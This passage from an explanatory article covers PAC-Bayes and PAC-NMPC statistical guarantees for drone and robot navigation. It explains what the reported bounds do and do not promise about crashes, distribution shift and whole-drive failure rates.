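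Veer and Majumdar describe the last bound as a guarantee that the drone will, on average, get through 78.45% of new courses. The bound limits how much of the flight the drone misses on average, not how often it crashes. The cost of a run is $1 - t/12$, where $t$ is the time in seconds until the drone hits something, up to a maximum of 12. A drone would have the measured cost of 18.43% if it crashed at once in 18.43% of courses and completed the rest, but also if it crashed in every course after about 9.8 seconds.

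*PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) sets the cost at 1 for a collision and 0 for a clean flight, so its bound describes a success rate. The paper trains on 1,000 simulated courses and guarantees, with 99% confidence, that a small drone will succeed on at least 88.6% of new ones. The real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights. The exact 95% interval is 68% to 99%, which is consistent with the guarantee but too wide to confirm it. These flights used a simple steering formula instead of a neural network, and a computer calculated the depth readings from motion-capture data.

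Two later studies used neural networks with this type of drone. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) used such bounds to detect when new courses differ from the training courses in a way that affects performance. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) bounded how often a second network misses a coming crash or predicts one that doesn't happen. More recently, *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2025) combined the bounds with networks whose structure keeps the closed loop stable.

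The standard bound requires new courses to come from the same distribution as the training courses. Majumdar and colleagues also derived a version that allows the distribution to change by a limited amount, which the engineer has to state in advance. For a simulated ground robot trained mostly among smaller obstacles, this version guaranteed 80.3% success among larger ones, and the robot achieved about 91.8%.

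### Bounds recalculated on the move

In *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments*, Polevoy, Capalongo and colleagues (2026) calculate a new bound on the probability of breaking a safety limit every time the machine plans its next move. Networks trained by reinforcement learning estimate which situations are promising. A planner then simulates 1,024 possible paths over roughly the next second and uses them to choose a plan and calculate its bound.

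A small car steered by the trained network alone broke a limit in 7 of 100 simulated obstacle courses. With the planner, it broke none but got stuck in 3. At 95% confidence, the probability of a violation with the planner is below 3% per course. On a real car, the network alone failed in 3 of 20 courses and the planner in none, but 20 courses are too few to establish a difference. The researchers also flew a small fixed-wing aircraft with a depth camera and report that the method improved its navigation.

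Each bound is allowed a 5% chance of being wrong. When the researchers checked the car's bounds on collision risk against fresh simulated paths, only 0.34% were too low. But the car plans five times a second, so a 30-second drive involves 150 bounds, and at the permitted rate seven or eight of them could be wrong. Each bound also covers only the next 1.2 seconds. To find the failure probability of a whole drive, an engineer still has to run whole drives and count the failures.
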